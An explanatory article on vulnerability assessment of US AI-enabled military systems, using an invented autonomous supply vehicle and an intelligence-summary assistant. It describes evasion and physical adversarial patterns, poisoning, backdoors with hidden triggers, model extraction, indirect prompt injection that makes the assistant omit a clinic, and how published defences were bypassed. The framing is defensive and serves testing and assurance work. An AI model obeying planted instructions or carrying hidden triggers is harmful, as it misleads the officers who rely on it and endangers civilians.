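# How the United States assesses the vulnerabilities of AI-enabled military systems

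## What is a vulnerability assessment of a military AI system?

A vulnerability assessment of a military AI system is a structured search for weaknesses that could harm the mission, the system or people if an adversary exploited them or if foreseeable conditions, such as dust and darkness, exposed them. Assessors also judge how easily someone could exploit each weakness and what the consequences would be. The practice grew out of weapons testing and computer security. Weapons testers check whether equipment works when used by the troops who will depend on it, and computer security specialists look for ways an attacker could make it fail.

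Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* (2026) explains that federal law defines artificial intelligence broadly, as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by people. The model is usually the difficult part to assess. It is a mathematical function whose behaviour comes from training on examples, not from rules that a programmer wrote. An AI-enabled system is the whole vehicle, weapon, sensor or software tool in which at least one function depends on a model. The American armed forces already rely on such systems. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that use of the Maven Smart System has surged this year. Palantir Technologies built Maven, which is the Defense Department's flagship AI platform for command and control and for combining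 intelligence.

Since September 2025 the Defense Department has also called itself the Department of War. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) describes this as a secondary designation; a formal change would need an act of Congress. The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which promotes and supplies AI across the services, became the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026). Vincent reported that the office's website had moved to an address matching the new name by 24 November. The change followed a presidential order telling agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and did not alter the legal definition or the office's existing programmes.

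### Two invented systems

A hypothetical autonomous ground vehicle carries water and ammunition, but no people, along a dirt track from a depot to a company near the front. It steers using cameras and lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses. Similar systems exist or are planned. Soldier Systems' *Near Earth Autonomy Demonstrates Hazard Avoidance and Adaptive Mission Execution* (2026) reprints the maker's account of a converted Black Hawk helicopter that used a long-range lidar to avoid obstacles on a flight in Tennessee in November 2026. The Army also plans to test an autonomous armoured reconnaissance company and an autonomous breaching company.

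The path from data to military effect begins when a contractor drives similar trucks around test ranges, records what their cameras and lidar pick up, and pays people to label the tracks, ditches, rocks and people in the recordings. Training on the labelled recordings produces a model that estimates, several times a second, what lies ahead of the vehicle. Other software combines those estimates with a map and a satellite position, plans a route, and controls the steering and brakes. An operator at a control station watches four vehicles at once and can halt or redirect any of them. The military effect is whether the company gets its ammunition.

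A weakness can enter at any stage. If the recordings contain no snow, or if someone at the labelling firm tampered with them, the model is faulty before the Army receives it. The planning software may accept a forged satellite position even when the model identifies the road correctly. An operator with four screens and a slow radio link may approve a detour that he would have refused if he were less busy, and on some machines he may have no chance to intervene. Near Earth, for example, designed its helicopter to keep operating without continuous remote piloting or unbroken communications.

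The other invented system is an assistant that summarises intelligence for a targeting staff, the officers who propose what a force should strike. An officer types a question about a building. Software searches several databases of reports and passes the most relevant extracts to a large language model, which has learned from vast quantities of text to produce plausible text of its own. The model writes a summary with references, the officer uses the summary in deciding whether to nominate the building as a target, and a commander decides whether to strike it. CDAO has a real project in this neighbourhood, an "Agent Network" with the military's Indo-Pacific Command, whose plan includes deploying "initial targeting agents within the first year". (An agent, in this sense, is AI software that carries out a task in several steps with some independence.)

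Here too, the first weaknesses may be in the data. The company that trained the language model may never have shown the government what text it used, and the intelligence reports themselves may be wrong or planted. The search software may miss last week's report that a family has moved in. The model may present three reports from one informant as if they were three independent confirmations. An officer who must review twenty buildings before dawn may not open the references.

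### Errors, unfamiliar conditions and adversaries

On a clear day, on a track much like those in the training recordings, the vehicle's model will sometimes mistake a grey rock for a shadow. This is ordinary error, and testers can estimate its rate by counting the misses in repeated trials. If the vehicle completes 300 independent trials without missing an obstacle, they can be 95% confident that it misses one in no more than about 1% of trials, provided that the trials resemble its future journeys.

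That proviso does not hold in snow. A model trained only on summer recordings still returns an answer for every frame, often with no reliable sign that the answer is worthless, and the testers can infer very little about winter from their 300 clean runs. Unfamiliar conditions can cause failures like this without any enemy action. The assistant can fail in the same way when reports arrive in a dialect or format that was rare in its training data.

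A low average failure rate does not protect a system from an adversary who can choose its inputs. Suppose only one roadside object in a thousand confuses the vehicle's model and makes the vehicle stop. That may be tolerable as an accident rate. But an enemy who has tried a few thousand designs against a similar model can find one that works, print it on a board and set it up beside the track, where every vehicle in the convoy will pass it. Likewise, the assistant may rarely omit a nearby clinic by chance, but omit it reliably once somebody has planted a suitably worded document among its sources.

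The categories overlap in practice, since an enemy can exploit unfamiliar conditions by waiting for snow, but they are worth separating because the remedies differ. More training data may reduce ordinary error, and a commander can deal with unfamiliar conditions by forbidding winter use, but neither measure does much about the board. Robustness is how well a system keeps performing when its inputs or surroundings change, whether by accident or design. The term is only meaningful when the speaker names the change, because a vehicle that is robust to fog may still fail when it encounters a printed pattern.

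### A weak model and a weak system

Testing only the model can make the whole system look more or less vulnerable than it is, though the approach is appealing because a model is easy to copy and run. Suppose a vehicle uses one model to detect obstacles from camera images and another to detect them from lidar, and each misses one obstacle in fifty. If the misses were unrelated, both models would miss the same obstacle only once in 2,500 times. A vehicle that braked whenever either model reported an obstacle would then be much safer than one that relied on a single model, though it would also brake unnecessarily more often. Assessors have to examine the whole vehicle to learn whether the misses are unrelated. Thick dust, for example, can blind the camera and the lidar together, which would make both models miss the same obstacle more often than once in 2,500 times.

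The assistant, by contrast, might have a language model that summarises every extract faithfully but search software that draws on a shared folder to which hundreds of people can add files. An assessor who tested only the model would pass it, and the staff would still receive summaries of whatever someone chose to put in the folder.

### Why nobody can check a learned model line by line

In ordinary software, a programmer writes explicit rules, such as one that makes a vehicle brake if an obstacle is within twelve metres. A reviewer can read that rule, ask whether twelve metres is enough, and test the vehicle at eleven, twelve and thirteen. Large programs can't be checked completely either, but the reviewer can see where the decisions are in the code and choose tests accordingly.

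In training, by contrast, the computer starts with a very large set of adjustable numbers, often millions or billions. It guesses the label for an example, measures how far the guess is from the correct label, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many times across the whole collection of labelled examples. The result is a short program that multiplies and adds, plus the table of adjusted numbers. No line of the program mentions rocks, and an engineer could read all of the code without learning what the vehicle will do at a puddle.

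Testers also cannot try every input. The number of possible one-megapixel colour images, with 256 levels for each of three colours, has more than seven million digits, and nearly all of those images are meaningless static. Testers of other complicated machines sample instead. They measure an aircraft at a few speeds and heights and use physics to predict the rest. *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, from the Defense Department's office for developmental test, evaluation and assessment (DTE&A), explains that this is harder for learned models because small changes in the input can produce chaotic changes in the output, and testers have no underlying theory to predict how far a result at one point holds at the next. The office adds that such systems keep changing, which makes a fixed configuration to test "a thing of the past", and that the training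 data need their own evaluation.

DTE&A distinguishes test, which is measurement, from evaluation, which is judgement about what the measurements mean. Testers can't cover every condition, but evaluators still have to judge the system, so they must infer from limited evidence how it would behave in conditions that nobody measured. Much of the disagreement about whether a system is safe enough to field is about that inference.

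### The working vocabulary

A vulnerability is a weakness in a system, such as planning software that accepts a forged satellite position. A threat is a person, group or condition that could cause harm through that weakness, such as an enemy unit with a suitable transmitter. Exploitability is how easily the weakness could be exploited, given the access, skill, equipment and time required. Consequence is what happens to the mission and to people if the weakness is exploited. A weakness with no plausible threat may deserve little attention, though new threats can appear faster than a programme can replace a fleet of vehicles.

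Test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) is the full set of checks on a system. Verification checks that engineers built the system as specified, and validation checks that it does what its users need. A system built exactly to specification can still fail validation. Developmental testing takes place during design and engineering, to find faults and check specifications. Operational testing has typical users operate the system in realistic conditions, to judge whether it is effective (it accomplishes the mission), suitable (troops can run and maintain it) and survivable (it withstands attack). In GovernmentCIO Media's *DOD CDAO Defines AI Goals For Warfighter Support*, Jane Pinelis, as CDAO's chief of AI assurance, used the same three terms to describe her directorate's goal of supplying arguments and evidence that AI-enabled systems meet their users' requirements.

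A red team is a group authorized to emulate a potential adversary's attack in order to improve security by demonstrating what successful attacks do and what works for the defenders. This is the civilian standards institute's definition, as given in *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). An AI red team emulates such attacks on an AI-enabled system. Its results are one source of evidence in an assessment, and a poor source on some questions. For example, a red team may fail to break in because the system is strong or because the team ran out of time.

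### The steps of an assessment

Assessors start by defining the mission, because the same behaviour can be harmless in one place and deadly in another. A vehicle that halts whenever its model is uncertain is safe on a training range, but on a road under enemy observation it becomes a target when it halts, and an enemy could trigger a halt deliberately to make it easier to attack. So the assessors write down what the vehicle must do, in what terrain and weather, how many lost loads the company can bear, and who gets hurt if it fails. For the assistant, they need to know whether officers use the summaries to choose which reports to read or as a substitute for reading them.

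Then they map every sensor, dataset, model, radio link, maintenance port and person on the path from data to effect, and record who supplies each. They may find that the assistant depends on a model that its maker updates every few weeks, or that the vehicle's data labels came from a subcontractor nobody in the programme office has met.

After making the map, assessors choose adversaries and decide what access each one has. A militia member can place objects beside the road, while an intelligence service might capture a vehicle and extract its model, or recruit someone at the labelling firm. These choices largely determine the results. Assuming too much access can make a system look more vulnerable than it is. DARPA notes that researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories where they control the data and can look inside the model, so the findings may not carry over to real operations.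 Assuming too little access can make a system look safer than it is, which is probably more dangerous because nobody learns of the mistake until an enemy has more access than the assessment allowed for.

Testing usually begins with recorded data and simulation, which are cheap, and moves towards trials of the complete vehicle on a range, where soldiers operate it and a red team attacks it. The testers record how often each attack worked, under what conditions and after how many attempts. An attack that succeeds once in forty tries in dry weather is a different finding from one that succeeds every time. Practice has lagged in the later, more realistic stage. In March 2025 Nathaniel Bastian, who manages DARPA's SABER programme on red-teaming such systems, said that no well-developed capability existed to assess AI-enabled battlefield systems already in use.

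The assessors next rate each finding by its exploitability and its consequence. The printed board is cheap to make and stops one convoy. Loading an altered model through a maintenance port at the depot would take an insider and some skill, but it could disable every vehicle on the same day. The ranking of the two depends on the mission and the enemy, and two competent teams could reasonably disagree about it. Multiplying a score out of five for exploitability by another for consequence produces a single number but doesn't resolve that disagreement.

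For each finding, somebody with authority must then fix the weakness or accept the risk. The programme could fix a weakness without changing the model, for example by locking the maintenance port, requiring the operator to confirm any long halt, or keeping the vehicle off roads that the enemy can watch. Accepting the risk is legitimate when the load is urgent and the alternative is to send a truck with a driver, but a named person should make that decision deliberately and record the reason.

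After a fix, the team checks that the old attack no longer works, and with a learned model it must also repeat trials that the old model passed. A programmer who corrects one rule in ordinary software can often show which other parts depend on it. Retraining the vehicle's model on pictures of printed boards, however, may change any of its numbers, so a vehicle that now drives past the board may also have become slightly worse at detecting people. DTE&A calls for testing and assessment to continue after fielding, since the model, its surroundings and the enemy all keep changing.

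## How can an AI-enabled military system be made to fail?

An attacker can deceive the supply vehicle's model with objects beside the track, corrupt the model's training data, tamper with the vehicle's software before delivery, or jam its radio. Two public references classify the methods that target AI models. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out the taxonomy of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), last updated in March 2025. MITRE ATLAS (2020) lists attackers' methods and past cases, and is maintained by MITRE, a non-profit corporation that does research for the federal government.

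The MITRE ATLAS catalogue is growing quickly. Its *Updates* (2025) listed 66 techniques and 33 case studies in September 2025, and *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide from the training firm CyberDefenders, gives about 101 techniques and 57 case studies for the May 2026 release. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes many new entries on language models and agents. These totals reflect what people have reported, so they don't show that attacks have become more common at the same rate.

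NIST's taxonomy covers attacks that exploit the way models learn from data, and leaves ordinary computer intrusion to other references. ATLAS covers both, because an attacker often has to steal a password before reaching a model. According to CyberDefenders, 14 of ATLAS's 16 categories of attacker goals come from MITRE's older catalogue of computer intrusions. The two new categories are gaining access to a model and preparing an attack on it.

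### Stage, knowledge and access

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the stage of the system's life at which they occur, and by what the attacker wants, controls and knows. An attacker may want to make the system give wrong answers, steal secrets from it, or make it too slow or unreliable to use. With language models, the attacker may also want to bypass the maker's restrictions. The table below applies this scheme to the supply vehicle and the intelligence assistant, and adds attacks on sensors and links.

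| Attack | Stage | What the attacker needs to reach | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Use | The input, or the scene in front of the sensor | The vehicle misses an obstacle |
| Poisoning | Training or retraining | Some of the training data or labels | The model gets worse in general, or errs on chosen cases |
| Backdoor | Training or delivery, then use | The data, code or model, and later the input | The model works normally until a trigger appears |
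| Model extraction | Use | Repeated answers from the model, or captured hardware | The enemy has a copy to practise on |
| Indirect prompt injection | Use | A document that the assistant will read | A summary leaves out a clinic |
| Supply-chain compromise | Any stage, including updates | A supplier's data, model or software | Any of the results above |
| Cyber or electronic attack | Mostly use | A network, radio link or sensor | The vehicle loses its position or its operator |

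An attacker may know a lot about a model but have little access to the system that uses it, or the reverse. A militia member, for example, may have downloaded the model that the contractor started from, and know all of its parameters, but be able to affect the vehicle only by putting things beside the road. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model. In a black-box attack, he knows little or nothing about it, though he may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. Grey-box attacks fall in between. Testers use white-box attacks to find the worst case, but Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical.

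A black-box attacker has two main methods. He can submit inputs, observe the outputs and adjust, and recent versions of this method typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to fool an image model. Or he can train a substitute model, develop an attack against it, and use that attack on the real one. This often works because models trained for the same task tend to make similar distinctions. An enemy could not normally query a vehicle on a supply route, so he would probably depend on the second method unless he captured one.

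### Altered inputs

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the input to a finished model so that the model gives a wrong answer. Suppose that $x$ is a camera image of a rock on the track, $y$ is the correct label, and $f_\theta$ is the model, with $\theta$ standing for its adjusted numbers. The loss $L$ is the error that engineers reduce in training by adjusting $\theta$. The attacker leaves $\theta$ alone and looks for a change $\delta$ to the image that makes the loss as large as possible, within a fixed budget $\varepsilon$:

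$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \; L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

The double bars stand for the size of the change, which is often measured as the largest change to any single colour value. With a limit of 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, the attacker may alter every value by up to about 3% of the scale, which a person would hardly notice. An attacker with access to the model's internals can calculate whether raising or lowering each value increases the loss, move every value slightly in that direction, trim any change that exceeds the limit, and repeat.

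Small changes to an image can have a large effect because they add up. As a simplification, suppose the model's score for "rock" is a weighted sum of the three million colour values in a one-megapixel image, and each weight is either plus or minus 0.001. Random noise that moves each value up or down by 0.01 typically shifts the score by about 0.017, since most of the increases and decreases cancel out. An attacker who also moves each value by 0.01, but matches the direction of every change to the sign of its weight, shifts the score by 30, more than 1,700 times as much. Real models are more complicated, but they often behave somewhat like weighted sums when the changes are small. This is why a vehicle that handles grainy images well may still be easy to deceive.

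Nobody standing beside a track can adjust the individual pixels in a vehicle's camera. He can, however, choose a printed pattern $p$, which the camera will then see from many distances and angles, in sun and in shade. So he looks for the pattern with the highest average loss over all those views:

$$\max_{p \in P} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(t(x,p)),\, y\big)\Big]$$

Here $P$ is the set of patterns that fit on the board in colours the printer can produce, $t$ is one combination of viewpoint and lighting, $T$ is the range of combinations the attacker expects, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average. The method is usually called expectation over transformation. The pattern can be visible, provided nobody thinks it worth removing. But the attacker has to guess $T$, and the pattern may not work under conditions he leaves out, such as mud, dusk or the distortion of the vehicle's own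 lens.

### What happened when researchers tried it on real objects

Physical attacks are about a decade old. In early work described by Vassilev and colleagues, Sharif and colleagues printed spectacle frames that made face-recognition systems miss the wearer or mistake the wearer for someone else. In a later paper, from 2018, Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign. The stickers caused the intended misreading in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of video frames taken from a moving car. Researchers then moved on to object detectors, which are harder to fool because the attacker has to defeat them at many positions and scales.

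The sticker experiments used models that academics had trained. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) is the first large-scale measurement of such attacks on commercial systems. Some published attacks worked 100% of the time against certain functions of certain products but did not carry over to others, and the overall success rate was much lower than the earlier literature had suggested.

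A likely reason is that many commercial systems store the locations of signs they have detected, in a memory outside the model. If the system detects a stop sign once from sixty metres away, it may keep that sign in memory even if the stickers fool the model in every later frame. To hide the sign, the attacker would then need to fool the model from the first clear view onwards. The same memory might help an attacker who wants to show the car a fake sign, since a brief false detection could persist.

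MITRE's red team attacked a commercial face-identification service, using a physical disguise or object to make the service report a particular wrong identity. PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures*, a copy of the ATLAS entry, divides the exercise into ten steps. Several were ordinary intrusion techniques, such as finding valid accounts. A team that tested only the face model in a laboratory would have missed them.

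None of these trials took place under fire, in dust, or against a vehicle whose crew was trying to avoid deception. According to *SABER*, DARPA's page on its red-team programme, nobody had demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, which leaves the risk to fielded systems largely unknown. The lack of demonstrations could mean that the risk is small or that hardly anyone has tried the attacks in those settings.

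### From a missed frame to a collision

A model's error rate does not directly give the system's failure rate, because other software combines the model's answers over time. Suppose the supply vehicle has a tracker that confirms an obstacle only when the model has detected it in at least three of five consecutive frames. This stops the vehicle from braking at every flicker. If the model detects a real obstacle in each frame with probability $p$, and the frames are independent, the chance that the tracker confirms it within five frames is

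$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k} p^k (1-p)^{5-k}$$

With $p = 0.9$, this comes to about 0.99. If an enemy covers the obstacle with a pattern that reduces $p$ to 0.5, the result falls to 0.50, so the chance of failure rises from less than 1 in 100 to 1 in 2.

But at ten frames a second, the vehicle gets fifty frames in the five seconds before it reaches the obstacle, or ten separate groups of five. If all the frames were independent, the tracker would fail in all ten groups only once in 1,024 approaches. An assessor could use this calculation to argue that the pattern hardly matters.

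The argument fails because the frames are not independent. The same pattern is in front of the camera the whole time, the light barely changes in five seconds, and the same model processes every frame. If the pattern prevents detection in one frame, it will probably do so in the next. In an extreme case, the pattern might work in every frame on half of all approaches, perhaps those with the sun behind the vehicle, and in no frames on the other half. The average detection rate per frame would still be 0.5, but the vehicle would fail to confirm the obstacle on half of its approaches, however many frames it collected.

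The average per-frame detection rate can also hide how often the tracker fails. If the model detects the obstacle in 90% of frames and the misses are scattered at random, the tracker fails 0.9% of the time. If the model instead sees the obstacle in every frame on nine approaches out of ten and in no frame on the tenth, the average is still 90%, but the tracker fails 10% of the time. Within a single group of five frames, correlation between frames can lower the confirmation rate, as it does here, or raise it. At an average of 30%, for example, the tracker would confirm the obstacle about 16% of the time if the frames were independent, and 30% of the time if the model saw the obstacle in either all five frames or none. The assessor therefore needs to record whole approaches and count each as one trial, rather than treat thousands of pooled frames as separate pieces of evidence.

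Whether the vehicle crashes also depends on how close it gets before the pattern stops working. At 10 metres per second, with a one-second delay before braking and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the vehicle travels 10 metres before the brakes act and another 10 while they do, so it must confirm the obstacle at least 20 metres away. A pattern that fools the model from 60 metres to 25 causes a late but safe stop, whereas one that keeps working down to 15 metres causes a collision. The two patterns might have similar average success rates in a laboratory.

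### Corrupted training data

In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the data a model learns from. If this makes the model worse at everything, testers will usually notice the drop in accuracy. Targeted poisoning is harder to detect because it changes the model's answers on only a few chosen cases, such as one type of barrier, so the average score hardly moves.

An attacker at the labelling firm could attach wrong labels, but an enemy may also be able to poison the training data without changing any labels. If he knew that engineers retrained the vehicle's model on recordings from its journeys, he could leave painted crates beside the track for weeks. Labellers would correctly mark the crates as harmless clutter, and the retrained model might then ignore a painted crate that blocked the road. Researchers call this clean-label poisoning because every label is correct.

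Poisoning requires some control over training, which makes it difficult outside the laboratory, but Vassilev and colleagues list several real cases. Attackers sent millions of emails to corrupt Gmail's spam filter. Others submitted near-copies of a ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that checks suspicious files, to make it misclassify that family. Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's Tay chatbot in less than 24 hours in 2016. In every case, the developer kept updating the model with outside data after releasing it. Frequent retraining helps a military vehicle adapt to new terrain, but it also gives an enemy along the route more chances to influence the training data.

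### Hidden triggers

A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its input. In the first published demonstration, in 2017, Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images and relabeled those images as a class of their choice. The model learned to associate the patch with that class. The trigger can also be an ordinary object. Later researchers used sunglasses and earrings as triggers for face recognition.

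Two numbers describe how well a backdoor works. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs, with no trigger, that the model labels correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class, counting only inputs that do not really belong to it:

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \Pr[f(x) = y], \qquad \text{attack success rate} = \Pr[f(\tau(x)) = y^* \mid y \ne y^*]$$

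Here $\tau(x)$ is the input with the trigger added and $y^*$ is the class the attacker wants. Suppose a model without a backdoor labels 9,800 of 10,000 test images correctly and a model with one labels 9,780 correctly. That difference of 0.2 percentage points could easily be taken for chance. Yet the second model might also label 490 of 500 people wearing a certain armband as bushes, an attack success rate of 98%. An evaluator can measure clean accuracy without suspecting a backdoor, but he can measure the attack success rate only if he knows or guesses the trigger.

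Backdoors can survive further training. Vassilev and colleagues cite cases in which backdoors persisted after a customer adapted the model for its own use, and after developers gave the model extra safety training. They also cite a mathematical method for building backdoors that nobody could detect by inspecting the model, though it is unresolved whether anyone could use it in practice.

### Copied models and leaked information

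In model extraction, the attacker submits many inputs, records the answers, and trains a copy that behaves similarly. Recovering the original exactly is generally impossible, but an approximate copy may be enough. CyberDefenders describes a 2020 exercise in which Microsoft's red team rebuilt an internal model that approved requests for computing resources. The original was a black box, but the copy gave the team something close to white-box access. The team found inputs that the copy mishandled and used them to make the original approve requests it should have refused.

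An enemy who captured a vehicle could try to read the model directly from the vehicle's memory instead of querying it. If every vehicle carried the same model, losing one might weaken the whole fleet. An assessor should therefore ask how many vehicles share a model and how soon the programme could replace that model.

Attackers may also want the information a model holds. They can sometimes tell whether a particular record was in the training data, or get a language model to repeat passages from it. Someone allowed to question the assistant but not to read the underlying intelligence reports might get it to repeat extracts from them word for word.

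### Hostile instructions in text

A language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's question and any retrieved documents as one stream of text, with no separate channel for commands. An attacker can therefore insert a sentence into a document and have the model treat that sentence as an instruction, which is called indirect prompt injection. In direct prompt injection, the user types the hostile text, for example to get around the model's restrictions.

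Researchers have used indirect injection to produce false summaries, hide chosen sources, and delay a model's answer by giving it a long task. In one experiment that Vassilev and colleagues cite, a single planted document was enough to control answers from a system that searched a collection before replying. To make the assistant omit a clinic, an attacker would need to get a document into one of the databases, but would not need to know the model's weights. Intelligence services routinely collect enemy documents, so a planted one could enter that way.

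A model is more dangerous when it can take actions. An assistant that only writes summaries can mislead an officer, but an agent with access to email or other software could forward a file or change a record. Testers of the military's chat tools therefore have to examine what a model is allowed to access and do, as well as the text it produces.

### Suppliers, sensors and links

A supplier can introduce any of these weaknesses, knowingly or not. Developers often start from a model that another company trained on text and images from thousands of websites, and usually no single organisation controls all of that data. Some public datasets are only lists of web addresses, so an attacker may be able to buy an expired address and replace the content there.

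Engineers often store a model's numbers at lower precision so that it can run on a vehicle's small computer. Vassilev and colleagues warn that this compression can make the model easier to deceive, and they cite work in which a language model appeared harmless at full precision but became harmful after compression. Testers should therefore examine the version installed on the vehicle.

Other attacks leave the model unchanged and interfere with its inputs. Jamming drowns a radio or satellite signal in noise, and spoofing replaces it with a forgery. MITRE D3FEND's *Physical Countermeasures*, which reproduces an ATLAS definition, includes decoys, disguises, and laser pointers and light bulbs that degrade a sensor. An intruder on the vehicle's internal network could send the model false images, which it would then classify correctly. Some inputs overload a model by making it do much more computation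 than usual. This can delay its output, and an obstacle warning that arrives two seconds late may be useless.

### Defences, and why many of them failed

Adversarial training is the most direct defence against evasion. Engineers attack their own model during training and add the altered images, with the correct labels, to the data. This makes the model harder to fool with similar changes, but training takes more computation and the model usually loses some accuracy on ordinary images. A programme office might have to accept a vehicle that is harder to fool with printed patterns but fails to detect slightly more rocks in normal conditions.

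Randomised smoothing adds noise to many copies of an image and takes the model's most common answer. It can guarantee that no change below a certain total size will alter that answer. A sticker usually falls outside the guarantee, because it changes a few pixels by a large amount. Formal verification proves mathematically that a model will behave correctly within stated limits, but it is slow and works mainly on small models.

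Many other defences appeared effective when they were published but failed soon afterwards. Vassilev and colleagues recount how Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting altered images, and how Tramèr and colleagues defeated thirteen defences by designing an attack for each one. Often the defence had blocked one way of finding a weakness without removing it. Some defences, for instance, made it hard to calculate which changes to an input would increase the model's error, and attackers learned to approximate the calculation. A report that a defence stops 95% of attacks therefore means little unless the testers knew how the defence worked and tried to get round it.

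Defences against poisoning and backdoors have similar limits. Engineers can look for unusual training examples, but this works less well when the attacker has planted only a few. They can also try to reconstruct a hidden trigger, but most methods assume the trigger is a fixed pattern in an image. Restricting who can change the data and recording where each item came from are simpler measures that don't depend on guessing the attack.

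Extra sensors don't always protect a system from attack. The ATLAS entry on physical attacks, in the copy at PromptRiskDB, recommends using several kinds of sensor because an attacker would have to deceive them all. Vassilev and colleagues report that models which combine different kinds of data can still fail when an attacker alters only one kind, and that researchers have found efficient ways to attack several at once. Both may be right, because separate camera and lidar models give some protection when the camera fails, but a single model that combines both and relies mostly on the camera may not.

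Developers defend against prompt injection by training models to give less weight to instructions in retrieved text and by adding filters that screen for hostile passages. As of March 2025, Vassilev and colleagues found that no available measure gave full protection, and they suggested designing systems on the assumption that some attacks will succeed. For the assistant, this could mean restricting who can add documents, preventing the model from sending messages, and requiring officers to open the original report before they nominate a building.

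### Would an enemy bother?

Military planners should probably worry more about mud, netting, jammers and stolen passwords than about patterns optimised to fool a model. These methods are cheap, armies already know how to use them, and they require no knowledge of the model. Attackers have also used simple methods against civilian systems. Among 4,600 web pages that a commercial detector of fraudulent sites had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 that attackers had altered to evade it, using techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring. ID.me, an identity-checking service, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, including some by people wearing masks or holding up pictures of somebody else.

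MITRE ATLAS labels an attack technique "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" if a real attacker has used it in an incident. PromptRiskDB's copy of ATLAS lists attacks through the physical environment as demonstrated. An assessor with a limited budget could reasonably start with realized techniques.

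Simple methods can also exploit the model. Netting that hides a truck from a detector is an evasion attack, even if nobody used mathematics to design it, and a programme that tests only for optimised patterns would miss it. The expense of a sophisticated attack is mostly in developing it the first time. Once a laboratory has found a pattern that works against a widely used model, a soldier with a printer can copy it. A crew will usually notice a dead radio but may not notice that a model has been deceived, because the model may report an empty road with high confidence.

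For the supply vehicle, then, it makes sense to test dust, netting, decoys and jamming first, and to use any remaining resources to test optimised patterns. For the assistant, however, testers should plant documents containing prompt injections from the start, because the attack is simple and requires only a hostile sentence in a document that the system will retrieve.

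## How are systems tested before they are fielded?

The Defense Department tests an AI-enabled system in stages, starting with plans and data, which take little effort to check, and finishing with troops operating the complete system on a range. For the supply vehicle, the stages would be a test strategy, checks on its data and models, simulation, hardware-in-the-loop testing, integration testing, a developmental field trial and an operational test. The stages overlap in practice, and engineers may have to return to the training data if any stage reveals a serious fault.

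### The rules and the advice

Three sets of documents cover this process, and only one of them is binding. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect on 9 December 2024, governs operational testing and live-fire testing, in which testers attack a system, traditionally with real munitions, to see how well it survives. The manual uses the word "must" for most of its duties, and a programme overseen by the director of operational testing (DOT&E) needs the director's approval to depart from them. In March 2026, DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) announced a plan to "reexamine and overhaul" test policy, guidance and manuals, so parts of the manual may have changed since.

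The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) advises government test teams on testing during design and engineering. The department called it an initial release and expected to update it. The guidebook mainly recommends involving testers from the start of development, supplementing physical tests with mathematical proof, writing testable requirements, and drawing on early results when deciding how troops will use the system.

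CDAO's test strategy frameworks are also advisory. The guidebook covers their four focus areas and includes recommended actions on how people and machines work together. Manual 5000.101 makes CDAO responsible for issuing guidance and best practices for testing AI, so a programme may use the frameworks to write its test strategy but must still meet the manual's requirements. Renaming CDAO did not end its existing programmes, which suggests that the frameworks still stand as advice.

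The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as the vehicle's obstacle model did. It excludes generative AI, including the intelligence assistant's language model, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The guidebook leaves generative AI and a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning to later editions. The official process therefore fits the supply vehicle much better than the assistant, though the manual would not cover a route planner trained by reinforcement learning.

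### Writing the test strategy

The test strategy starts from the vehicle's mission, the enemy's likely methods and the programme's requirements. Before anyone measures the vehicle, reviewers check whether each requirement is testable. For example, "detects a standing adult at 40 metres on at least 99% of approaches, by day and by night" is testable, but "detects people reliably" is not.

Test planning produces a strategy, a budget and contract terms. Manual 5000.101 requires the strategy to include short documents describing each dataset and model, the measures testers will use, a plan for simulation, and a plan to monitor the system later. Test organisations must also work with the programme manager on contracts that give them access to the contractor's training data, trained models and training methods. If the programme office fails to buy that access, testers may have to judge the model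 only by its outputs.

A test strategy can't reveal faults in a vehicle that hasn't been built yet, and it can introduce errors of its own. If planners assume that the vehicle will keep to gravel tracks, later tests may never include a river crossing.

### Checking the data and the model

At the next stage, testers receive the contractor's datasets and trained models. The manual distinguishes four kinds of dataset. Developers train the model on training data and adjust its settings using validation data drawn from the same population. They share a test dataset with the government's testers so both can score the finished model the same way. The testers keep an independent test dataset to themselves. It must share no items with the other three, represent real operations, and include both familiar and unfamiliar examples.

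The independent dataset matters because developers can overfit to a test without cheating. Suppose the contractor trains twenty versions of the obstacle model and keeps the one with the best score on the shared test data. Part of that version's lead will be luck and will disappear on new recordings. The contractor can also overfit to the independent dataset if testers repeatedly report results on it while the contractor is adjusting the model. The manual calls for the dataset to grow over time, which should help.

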